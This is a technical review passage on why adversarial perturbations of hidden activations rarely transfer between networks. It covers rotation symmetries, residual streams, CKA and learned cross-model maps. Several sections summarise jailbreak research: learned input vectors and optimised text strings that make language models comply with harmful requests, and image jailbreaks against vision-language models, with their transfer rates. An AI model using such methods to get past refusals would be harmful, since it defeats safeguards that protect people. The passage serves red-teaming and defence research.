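Once rotated into the twin's coordinates, the attack vector has the same length and does the same harm as it did to the original network. The twin is as vulnerable as the original, and the unrotated vector failed because the attacker wrote it in the wrong coordinates.

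An attacker who can read both networks' activations can work out $Q$ from $H$ inputs if their representations are linearly independent. If the two sets of representations match only approximately, the usual method is to find the orthogonal matrix that brings them closest together. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) defines the remaining gap as the Procrustes distance, which is zero for exact twins.

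The argument for identical outputs also works for any invertible matrix, including one that stretches the representation. Suppose the twin's activations are ten times smaller than the original's and its readout weights are ten times larger. Its outputs are the same, but adding $d$ to its activations changes them ten times as much. Vector lengths are therefore comparable between two networks only if their activations have similar scales.

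### Rotations and nonlinear units

Most networks apply a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, to each activation separately. Rotating the activations after this function doesn't change the network's output if the next layer reverses the rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) tests this on a small network with 16 hidden ReLU units that separates two crescents of points. Rotating the hidden activations and adjusting the next layer to match left the outputs unchanged to machine precision. Without the adjustment, the rotation changed the outputs by as much as 25.5.

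But ordinary training could not produce such a twin with the same design as the original network, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and a random rotation makes about half of the activations negative. The twin needs an extra matrix between the ReLUs and the next layer.

Rotating the numbers before they reach the ReLUs does not work either. A ReLU layer turns $(0,-1)$ into $(0,0)$. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the same vector is $(1,0)$, which the layer leaves unchanged. No matrix can turn $(0,0)$ into $(1,0)$, so no linear adjustment of the next layer can make the two networks agree.

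*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which matrices a layer of such units allows. These are the invertible matrices $A$ for which some matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Az)=B\sigma(z)$ for all $z$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The next layer can then absorb the inverse of $B$, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

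| Function applied to each unit | Changes of coordinates it allows |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) | Reordering the units |
| A fixed power, such as squaring | Reordering the units and multiplying each by a nonzero number |

*Relative Representations* (2024) includes GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, among those that allow only reordering and rescaling.

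To test the theory, Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer convolutional network with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and transformed the numbers entering one layer's ReLUs. They froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random changes of the kind ReLUs allow. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated one layer after another in a similar network, each time freezing the rotated layers and retraining those above. The errors rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The theorem's free rotation therefore describes such networks poorly, since their units are tied to particular axes.

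### What a random reordering leaves

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, the matrix $Q$ is a permutation. Let $\pi$ be the reordering, so that the best attack on the original has the transfer ratio

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,w_{\pi(i)}}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When every order is equally likely, $w_{\pi(i)}$ is on average the mean of all the weights, $\bar w$. The expected ratio is therefore

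$$\mathbb E[R]=\frac{\bar w\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(\text{mean of }w)^2}{\text{mean of }w^2}.$$

Call this number $\rho$. It is 0 if the weights average zero, and 1 if they are all equal. The standard deviation of $R$ is $(1-\rho)/\sqrt{H-1}$, so in a wide layer $R$ is almost always close to $\rho$. The table gives examples for 512 units, where $R$ would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.044 under a random rotation.

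| Readout weights | Expected ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.011 |
| Mean equal to the standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.022 |
| Mean a tenth of the standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.044 |
| Mean zero | 0 | 0.044 |

Reordering the entries of a vector never changes their average, so the part of $w$ that points along $(1,1,\dots,1)$ is unchanged by every permutation, while the rest ends up in an almost random direction. A classifier with several classes compares scores, so the relevant vector is the difference between two readouts. The entries of that difference may average close to zero even if the weights of each readout do not.

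An attacker who does not know the order of the activations can use the part that survives reordering by adding the same amount to every activation. This does the same harm to every reordered twin, $\sqrt\rho$ times the maximum. In the third row of the table, that is 10% of the maximum, while the best attack on the original does 1% on average across the twins. Similarly, the direction that worked best across linear classifiers trained on separate samples was not the weight vector of any one of them.

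ReLU networks can also differ in the scale of each unit. Suppose the twin's unit $i$ is $c_i$ times as active and its readout weight is $w_i/c_i$. If the units are in the same order, the ratio is a weighted average of the values $1/c_i$, so it is always positive and may be larger than 1.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly permuting a model's weights might defend it. In this linear setting, the defence would prevent most of the harm only if $\rho$ is small, and an attacker who learned the permutation could undo it. Permuting the weights would have no effect on input-space attacks.

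### The residual stream of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most language models, does have one part that can be rotated freely, called the residual stream. This is a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each piece of text. Each block of layers reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back to the list. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that one can rotate the residual stream by any orthogonal matrix without changing the model's output.

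They use this to compress language models, by rotating the stream so that its least important directions line up with coordinates that they can delete. The theorem covers transformers that normalise the stream between blocks with RMSNorm, which in its simplest form divides the list by its length. Writing the stream as a row vector $x$, the construction is as follows:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which turns text into the initial stream, by $Q$. The stream is now $xQ$.
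2. RMSNorm divides $xQ$ by its length. Rotation preserves length, so the result is the old normalised stream multiplied by $Q$.
3. Put $Q^\top$ in front of each block's input matrix. This cancels the rotation, so the nonlinear functions inside the block receive the same numbers as before.
4. Multiply each block's output by $Q$, so that what it adds to the stream is in the rotated coordinates.
5. Put $Q^\top$ in front of the final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next piece of text.

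The new model gives the same output as the original for every text, but adding a vector to its stream has the effect that adding a rotated vector would have in the original. The rotation doesn't affect the elementwise nonlinear functions inside the blocks, because the full matrices on either side of them absorb it.

Many transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the list and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Neither operation commutes with a general rotation. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the average singles out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the matrices before LayerNorm and the scales into the matrices after it. This leaves plain RMSNorm, to which the theorem applies.

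*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that $Q$ can also be a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns. This gives a wider transformer that computes the same function. The wider model's residual stream has more coordinates, so an attacker could not even add the original vector to it.

### Axes that training prefers

The theorem allows every rotation, but training may not produce all of them equally often. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took values far larger than the rest. If the model's features pointed in random directions, each would spread over many coordinates, and such outliers would be very rare.

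Elhage and colleagues measured the effect by kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with more extreme values. The stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. They also rotated the weights of a trained model that used a form of RMSNorm with a single learned scale, and its loss hardly changed. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed as well as the ordinary one. Both results show that the model's performance does not depend on its extreme values lying along particular axes.

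They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. That left Adam, the training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight according to that weight's past gradients, so its path depends on the choice of coordinates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient itself, so rotating the weights only rotates its path. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model with each algorithm. With Adam, the kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal value. With SGD, it stayed near the normal value throughout, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the effect in small models, but Caples and Neuhaus did not repeat the comparison in a large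 one.

Preferred axes do not necessarily make a vector transfer. Adam treats all coordinates alike, and reversing a coordinate's sign simply reverses its steps. If the starting weights are also random and symmetrical around zero, an RMSNorm transformer has no reason to give a feature the same coordinate, or the same sign, in two training runs. Suppose that two models differ only by a random reordering and random sign changes $s_i=\pm1$. The transfer ratio is then

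$$R=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,w_i\,w_{\pi(i)}}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Its mean is zero because the signs are random. Averaging its square leaves only the terms $w_i^2w_{\pi(i)}^2$, which give a variance of exactly $1/H$, the same as for a random rotation.

Large harm can be far more likely under a random reordering of the coordinates than under a random rotation. If nearly all of the readout's weight lies on one coordinate, the reordering has a 1 in $H$ chance of leaving that coordinate in place, which makes the ratio close to 1 or −1. With 4,096 coordinates, that chance is small, but under a random rotation even a ratio of 0.1 is almost impossible. Outliers in the activations do not by themselves mean that the readout is this concentrated.

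### Networks that also differ in function

Separately trained networks are not identical, but their units correspond better than they would after a random rotation. Khosla and Williams paired the most similar units in different image networks and calculated the average correlation between them. They then gradually rotated one network's activations and repeated the measurement. The correlation fell as the rotation increased, whether the networks differed in random seed, design (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

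The correspondence is far from complete. Brown and colleagues reordered the units of two ResNet20s to match as closely as possible, and found that the match hardly improved when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, the match was worse than between two untrained networks. This is compatible with Khosla and Williams's results because they used a different baseline, the same two trained networks with one rotated. Neither result means that a vector will transfer unchanged, because both teams matched up the units first, and an attacker who adds the same vector to both networks does not.

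Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The coordinates of the later layers then matched significantly better between the two networks. Each block in these networks adds to a residual stream, so the shared blocks may determine the coordinates that the later ones use.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. To extend the model to this case, suppose that the target's readout is $Q^\top v$, where $v$ has the same length as $w$ and makes an angle $\theta$ with it. If the attacker doesn't know $Q$, the transfer ratio is the cosine between $w$ and $Q^\top v$, which has a typical size of $1/\sqrt H$ for any $\theta$. If the attacker knows $Q$ and adds $Q^{-1}d$, the ratio is $\cos\theta$. With 4,096 dimensions and a $\cos\theta$ of 0.5, knowing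 the coordinates raises the ratio from about 0.01 to 0.5, but a rotation that matches the representations can't remove the difference between the readouts. Input-space attacks no longer transfer perfectly between such networks either, and to first order their transfer again depends on the angle between the networks' input gradients.

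## Attacks on hidden layers of image classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues compared attacks on inputs with attacks on activations to see whether separately trained networks behave like the rotated twins. They started with ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds and were each about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10.

### One perturbation for every image

The attacks were universal, meaning that one perturbation had to work on every image. The researchers added it to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 of the source network. They added the same perturbation at the same place in the other networks.

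Pixel perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as the source network, or slightly less often. Activation perturbations fooled the source network just as well, but transferred only partly at layer 1 and had little effect on other networks at deeper layers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that attacks on the hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers also fail to transfer.

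Pixel attacks that use a universal perturbation have a good chance of transferring. The perturbation cannot exploit the details of a single image, so it has to rely on the parts of the source model's gradient that stay the same across images, and other networks are more likely to share those parts.

The layout of a convolutional layer may partly explain why layer 1 behaves differently. Its activations form a stack of maps, called channels, each of which keeps the spatial arrangement of the picture, so only the channels fail to correspond between networks. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first layer has 64 channels of 32 by 32 numbers, or 65,536 activations. A random rotation of all these numbers would leave a typical transfer ratio of $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 0.004. If the rotation mixes only the $C$ channels, in the same way at every position, the typical ratio is between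 $1/C$ and $1/\sqrt C$, and it is $1/\sqrt C$ when the perturbation has the same spatial pattern in every channel. This range is 0.016 to 0.125 with 64 channels, and 0.002 to 0.044 with the 512 channels of the last layers. These ratios are negative as often as positive, so they could produce some transfer between some pairs of networks, but not reliably.

The budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0, but how large a change each allows depends on the scale of the values being changed. If the budget limits the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.25 is 64 brightness steps and a budget of 1.0 allows any picture. Many programs first rescale the pixels to have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the same budgets about 16 and 63 steps. Even 16 steps is twice the limit Nakkiran used on the same dataset. Activations have no fixed range, and their size varies from layer to layer,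 so a budget of 0.25 may be large in one layer and small in another.

The mismatch matters less than it might seem, because the pixel attacks and the activation attacks were about equally successful on the source. All ten networks also have the same design and training, so a given layer should have activations of similar size in each. A more serious problem, as with other large pixel budgets, is that some of the pixel attacks' transfer may come from visible damage to the picture rather than from shared sensitivity to faint patterns. The activation attacks' failure to transfer is easier to interpret, because a vector that fools the source but not another network can't simply be so large that it would fool any network.

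### Learned input vectors for language models

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector by looking it up in a table, and each model has its own table. Someone with access to the model's internals can skip the table and put learned vectors in front of the text, even if those vectors don't correspond to any words. Gupta and colleagues did this with eight language models to try to make them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The models used vectors of 2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, and the researchers tried each attack on the other models with vectors of the same length.

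Vectors that worked on their source model mostly failed on the others. However, the attack's success on the source model itself varied greatly with the random starting point. The eight models form only 14 ordered pairs of equal width. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this instability limits what they can conclude about language models.

The same kind of attack did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets, for up to 800 steps each, and saved a copy every 200 steps, which gave 13 models including the original. Success on the source model again varied from run to run, but many attacks worked as well on the other models as on the source, including models fine-tuned on a different dataset. Instability alone therefore cannot explain why attacks failed to transfer between independently trained models.

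The 2026 version of the paper calls geometric alignment the key mechanism. But fine-tuned siblings use nearly the same internal coordinates and also compute nearly the same function. The rotation theorem implies that rotating one sibling's coordinates would almost certainly break the transfer without changing that model's answers. Shared coordinates are therefore needed for an unchanged vector to transfer reliably, but the experiment does not show that they are enough. Testing this would require correcting the coordinates of an independent model and seeing whether the attack then works.

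### Cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment

Gupta and colleagues measured how similar the two models' activations were on 100 passages of web text. They first took the cosine between the models' activations for each passage and averaged the results. This measure compares the first number in one model's activations with the first number in the other's, and so on, so it depends on the coordinates each model uses.

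The second was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations. Let $A$ be a table with one row of activations per passage for one model, and let $B$ be the same for the other. The matrices $K=AA^\top$ and $L=BB^\top$ then hold the dot products between every pair of passages within each model, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the second model is a rotated copy of the first, then $B=AQ$ and $L=AQQ^\top A^\top=K$, so the score is 1.

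| Pairs of models | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independently developed | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

The independent pairs with the highest CKA scored about as high as the siblings, although learned vectors rarely transferred between independent models. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Model B's activations are those of Model A after a quarter turn anticlockwise:

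| Input | Model A | Model B | Score in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | −2 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

In a two-dimensional example, Model B's activations are Model A's rotated by a quarter turn. Model A's readout is (1, 0) and Model B's is (0, 1). The average cosine between their activations is 0, and the CKA is 1. Adding (3, 0) to the activations raises Model A's score by 3 and leaves Model B's unchanged, while adding (0, 3) raises only Model B's. If the rotation were a half turn, the CKA would still be 1, but adding (3, 0) would lower Model B's score by 3.

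Neither measure depends on how the later layers use the activations. Two models with identical activations would score 1 on both measures, but if their readouts were orthogonal, the best attack on one would have no effect on the other.

### How much similarity chance produces

Two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.022 in 2,048, so cosines below 0.05 are close to what unrelated coordinates would give.

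The CKA scores of independent models are harder to interpret, because CKA can also be high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score of two unrelated sets of activations rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For pure noise of equal strength in $d$ dimensions, measured on $n$ inputs, the chance score is roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 passages, this is 0.98. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score. If they varied equally in only 100 directions, it would be about 0.5.

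The formula that Gupta and colleagues print for CKA (centred kernel alignment) also omits the centring step, which subtracts each model's average activation first. Suppose 90% of the squared length of every activation comes from one fixed vector, different in each model, and the rest is unrelated between the models. The uncentred formula then gives a score of about 0.99. Scores from 0.4 to 0.99 could therefore reflect a lot of real similarity or very little. Shuffling the passages for one of the two models and recomputing the score would show how much of it is due to chance.

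### Convergence that leaves the coordinates free

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. The proposed convergence occurs across different designs, and even between image models and text models. Gupta and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 paper on text embeddings by Jha and colleagues, and suggest that convergence might one day allow a single representation-space attack to work on many models.

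The usual evidence that models converge on similar representations does not show that an attack on one model's hidden layer will work on another's. Researchers compare models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), or by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Rotating one model's representations changes neither measure, so two models could match perfectly on both and still respond to the same added vector in unrelated ways. For an attack to work on both models without being converted, they would also have to converge on the same coordinates.

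The evidence for convergence up to a rotation is disputed. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, and corrected each score by shuffling the images many times. They also corrected for reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, a common practice that favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from. After correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure of whether the two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 with ability. More able language models agreed more with the vision models on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

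A rotation preserves every distance, so two models that agree only on which inputs are neighbours must differ by more than a rotation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of local and global agreement differ in more than scale, because one compares relations between inputs and the other also depends on distances. A difference between their results therefore does not by itself show that models agree locally but not globally.

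### Fitting a rotation between language models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested whether a fitted rotation can map vectors between real language models, using the models' sensitive directions instead of their activations.

For a layer $\ell$, let $J_\ell$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, summed over the current and later positions in the text and averaged over many passages. If $u_t$ is the readout for word $t$, then

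$$v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

is the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, most raises the score of that word. Adding a small vector $\delta$ changes the score by about $v_t\cdot\delta$, before the model's final rescaling. Each model thus has one sensitive direction for every word.

The study compared 17 language models from five families in 56 ordered pairs, each made up of models from different families. For each pair, it took the directions of 6,000 words in both models and found the rotation $R$ that brought the two sets closest together. This rotation is $R=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_t b_ta_t^\top$, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the directions for word $t$ in the source and target models after subtracting each model's average. When the models have different widths, the same formula gives a map that rotates only the part of the space they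 can share.

They then rotated the directions of 300 other words and added them to the target's activations. A vector that promotes "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and "carburetor" less so. Murphy and Brostow therefore compared how each rotated vector and the target's own vector for the same word affected 2,499 other words. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of effects.

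| How the researchers obtained the vector | Middle of the network | Late in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map between the readouts alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched words | 0 or less | 0 or less |

The rotation achieves 92% of the correlation of the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, so most of the relationship a linear map can capture between these models is a change of orientation. The similarity disappears in the row for mismatched words, which is the closest to the theorem's random rotation. Part of the agreement comes from the readouts alone, which are similar across models even before considering any hidden layer.

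Murphy and Brostow also explain why angles inside a transformer have a definite meaning. Without normalisation, the next matrix could undo any stretch of the internal space, so the angles would be arbitrary. After RMSNorm, it can undo only a rotation combined with a uniform rescaling. This fixes the angles within each model, but it does not explain why two models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the models have learned the same relations between concepts, but they do not test this.

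Whether two models' activations differ by a rotation or a stretch also matters to an attacker. Suppose the source has activations $\phi(x)$ and readout $w$, and the target has activations $M\phi(x)$ and readout $(M^{-1})^\top w$, so the two models give the same outputs. Adding $d$ to the source's activations then changes the output as much as adding $Md$ to the target's. If $M$ is a rotation, it maps the source's best attack of a given length to the target's best attack of that length. If $M$ multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and $w=(1,1)$, the source's best attack maps to a vector along $(1,10)$, but the target's best attack points along $(1,0.1)$. The cosine between these directions is about 0.2, so the mapped attack changes the target's output about a fifth as much as the best attack of the same length.

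### Between language models and image classifiers

The rotations also worked, though more weakly, between language models and 19 vision transformers trained only to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on the names of almost 600 classes and tested it on 120 others.

Adding a rotated vector from a language model to a classifier raised the score of the matching class, relative to the other classes, by an average of 3.10. The classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5, and a rotation fitted to mismatched names raised it by 0.06. In the opposite direction, vectors from the classifiers raised the matching word's score by 3.11, compared with 15.7 for the language models' own vectors. The average effect was positive in both directions for each of the 437 pairs of models.

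About two thirds of the rise in the classifiers also went to closely related classes. The translated vector beat all of these relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. It therefore carried a broad category more reliably than a particular class.

Vision models trained without labels gave a different result, which shows that similar activations do not guarantee similar sensitive directions. The activations of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, resembled those of language models. But when the researchers added a classifier on top and computed the sensitive directions, these matched the language models' directions less closely than the directions from a network with random hidden layers did.

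### How well learned maps work elsewhere

Most other tests of learned maps use steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it reply in French. The mathematics is the same as for a representation-space attack. Mapping a steering vector from one model to another tends to work best when both models belong to the same family.

- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a linear map between the readouts of Llama 3 models of different sizes. In most cases, vectors from the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did.
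- In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that change the language of the reply moved from a small Gemma 2 model to a larger one. They worked almost as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others.
- *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that a steering vector from a small Llama model had much more effect on larger Llama models than on Qwen models.

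A learned map often includes an offset $p$ as well as a matrix $A$, taking an activation $h$ to $Ah+p$. A steering vector $v$ is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels when both are mapped: $(A(h+v)+p)-(Ah+p)=Av$. The paper on Gemma models therefore leaves the offset out when it translates steering vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which uses small models to steer large ones, instead defines the translated vector as $Av+p$. This adds the same $p$ for every target behaviour, so a test of this method should also measure the effect of $p$ alone.

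Finding the matching activation in another model is easier than using it to control that model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a learned map picked out the matching activation in 45% to 50% of cases, well above chance, for three pairs of models that generate text one token at a time. But when the researchers inserted translated activations into a model during generation, the outcome depended on the designs of the two models, and they conclude that such transfer is not universal.

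Some tests reveal little about the map because the steering itself is weak. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Translated vectors had a success rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target's own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the translated vectors was not statistically significant. The target's own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so even a perfect map would have almost no steering effect to transfer.

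Steering vectors are also probably easier to translate than optimised attacks. They come from words or from averages over many examples, so they probably represent something both models have learned. An attack optimised on one model can also use quirks that no other model shares, like the sampling noise in the linear classifiers. A rotation would move these quirks into the target's coordinates without making the target respond to them. It is therefore uncertain how much of an optimised attack would survive translation between independent language models, even where the same map translates steering vectors well.

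## Images and text as inputs to vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Most openly available ones have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts these into vectors like the ones a language model receives for words. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the user's text and produces a reply.

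```
picture -> image encoder -> projector ---+

+--> language model -> reply
text -> table of word vectors -----------+
```

All these models accept the same pixels, so changing the image is an input-space attack. But the vectors projected from the image enter the language model at the same place as the learned input vectors of Gupta and colleagues, which rarely worked on independently trained models. In experiments with altered images, some attacks hardly transferred, while others worked on many closed commercial models.

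### Images that override refusals

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for image jailbreaks that work on models other than the one they were made for. They used more than 40 open models with various image encoders and language models, and attacked 30 of them one at a time, aiming for images that would work with any harmful request. Every image succeeded on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

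Attacking several models at once did not help images transfer to other models. The researchers optimised a separate image against each of three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including with new requests, but on none outside it. Finding an image that worked on eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give the attacker too many options. A text attack of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) has roughly $10^{100}$ possible forms, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With so many options, an attack can exploit the quirks of eight models without relying on anything they share with a ninth. But the number of options cannot be the whole explanation, because the successful attacks described below could change each of 150,528 values by up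 to 16 brightness steps in either direction, which still allows more than $10^{228{,}000}$ perturbations.

The researchers then tested nearly identical models, which had the same encoder, language model and random starting weights in the projector, but differed in one detail of their later training. A separate language model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how harmful and useful the replies were. The attack raised this rating to about 87.5% on the source model.

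| How the target's training differed from the source's | Target's rating without the attack | Target's rating under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Additional data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Projector trained alone before joint training | – | No transfer |

When Schaeffer and colleagues used a single image to attack eight of these near-identical models together, it worked almost as well as possible on a ninth. The exception was again the model whose projector had first been trained alone. That extra stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point for joint training, so they infer that how image information enters the language model is critical. However, the language model then trains alongside a different projector, so it may also change differently.

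An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues reported that such images do transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues give several possible reasons for the disagreement. Niu and colleagues counted any reply that did not begin with a standard refusal as a success, and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one of Niu and colleagues' published examples without an image, the model gave almost the same reply.

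### Text attacks on similar models

Gupta and colleagues attacked the same family of models with text instead. For each of eight pairs of source models, drawn from a set of 16, they optimised a string of text against the pair and added it to harmful requests given to the other 14 models. Every attack transferred to some of those 14. A single string's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the target. Attacks succeeded more often when the target had the same language model as the sources, but sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

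The models received no picture in this experiment, so the encoder and projector did not affect the replies. The experiment essentially tested transfer between language models, and transfer was easier because several of them were fine-tuned versions of the same original. Even so, the result differed sharply from that for images, which failed to transfer even when the source and target had the same language model.

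### Does the projector explain the difference?

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the shared input of vision-language models, whereas an image acts more like a vector added to a model's activations, because each model has its own projector. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* makes the more specific claim that the projectors turn the same image perturbation into orthogonal vectors in different models, which prevents transfer.

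The rotation theorem alone predicts the opposite, because pixels are a shared input. Let $E$ be the encoder, $P$ the projector and $L$ the language model's score for the outcome that the attacker wants, so that $f(x)=L(P(E(x)))$. By the chain rule, the sensitive direction in the space of pixels is

$$\nabla_x f=J_E^\top J_P^\top g,$$

where $J_E$ and $J_P$ are the matrices of derivatives of the encoder and projector, and $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the projected vectors. If a second model's projector applies an extra rotation that its language model undoes, the rotation cancels, as it does between the rotated twins, and every image perturbation has the same effect on both models.

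Orthogonal projected vectors are not enough to prevent transfer, as an invented example shows. Three models share an encoder that outputs two numbers, $(a,b)$, and an attack on Model A's pixels raises $a$ by 1.

| | Projector's output | Score | Change in the projected vector | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $(a,b)$ | First number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Model B | $(b,a)$ | Second number | (0, 1) | 1 |
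| Model C | $(b,a)$ | First number | (0, 1) | 0 |

In both Model B and Model C, the change in the projected vector is orthogonal to the change in Model A. The attack still transfers fully to Model B, whose language model matches its projector. It fails on Model C because that model's score depends on $b$ instead of $a$, so its pixel gradient differs.

Text also passes through a model-specific part, the table of word vectors, but text attacks can still transfer, so having such a part is not enough to block transfer. For image attacks to fail to transfer, the encoder, projector and language model together must produce pixel gradients that differ between models. If two models share an encoder, the difference must come from $J_P^\top g$, which depends on both the projector and the language model.

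### Attacks that start after the projector

To support their explanation, Gupta and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of 100 photographs. After the projector, the average cosine similarity between any two models' representations was low. In the final layer, models that shared a language model had very similar representations. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the projectors make the models' representations different and that the language models make them similar again.

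However, some groups of models scored high after the projector on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations. Models that differ only by a rotation of their internal representations would have low cosine similarity and high CKA, and image attacks would transfer perfectly between them. But as in the comparison of language models, a high CKA on only 100 inputs could also be due to chance, and neither cosine similarity nor CKA can show whether the models' gradients differ.

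In a further experiment, the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and optimised a perturbation of the projected vectors directly. This perturbation did transfer to other models. The result is hard to reconcile with their general account, in which an attack on a representation should fail to transfer if the models' representations are dissimilar, as these were.

The two findings are compatible if the language models respond similarly to the same added vector. To first order, adding $\delta$ after the projector changes the score by $g\cdot\delta$, which does not depend on where the projector maps ordinary pictures. Fine-tuned versions of one language model probably have similar gradients $g$, even if their projectors map the same picture to different places. This kind of transfer would then not require similar representations of pictures. Transfer between models with independently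 trained language models would be harder to explain, given the results for learned input vectors.

The result gives the projector explanation some support. If two models share an encoder and have similar gradients $g$, but an image attack still fails to transfer, the remaining difference probably lies in their projectors. But an attack on the projected vectors can also use directions that no picture could produce, so the two attacks may work differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes the models' representations as having been aligned to restore transfer, but in the 2025 experiment the researchers bypassed the projectors and left the representations as dissimilar as before.

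A more direct test would measure the cosine between the pixel gradients of two models with the same encoder and the same original language model. Repeating the measurement after giving both models the same projector, with as little retraining as possible, would show how much of the difference between their gradients comes from the projectors.

### A model without a projector

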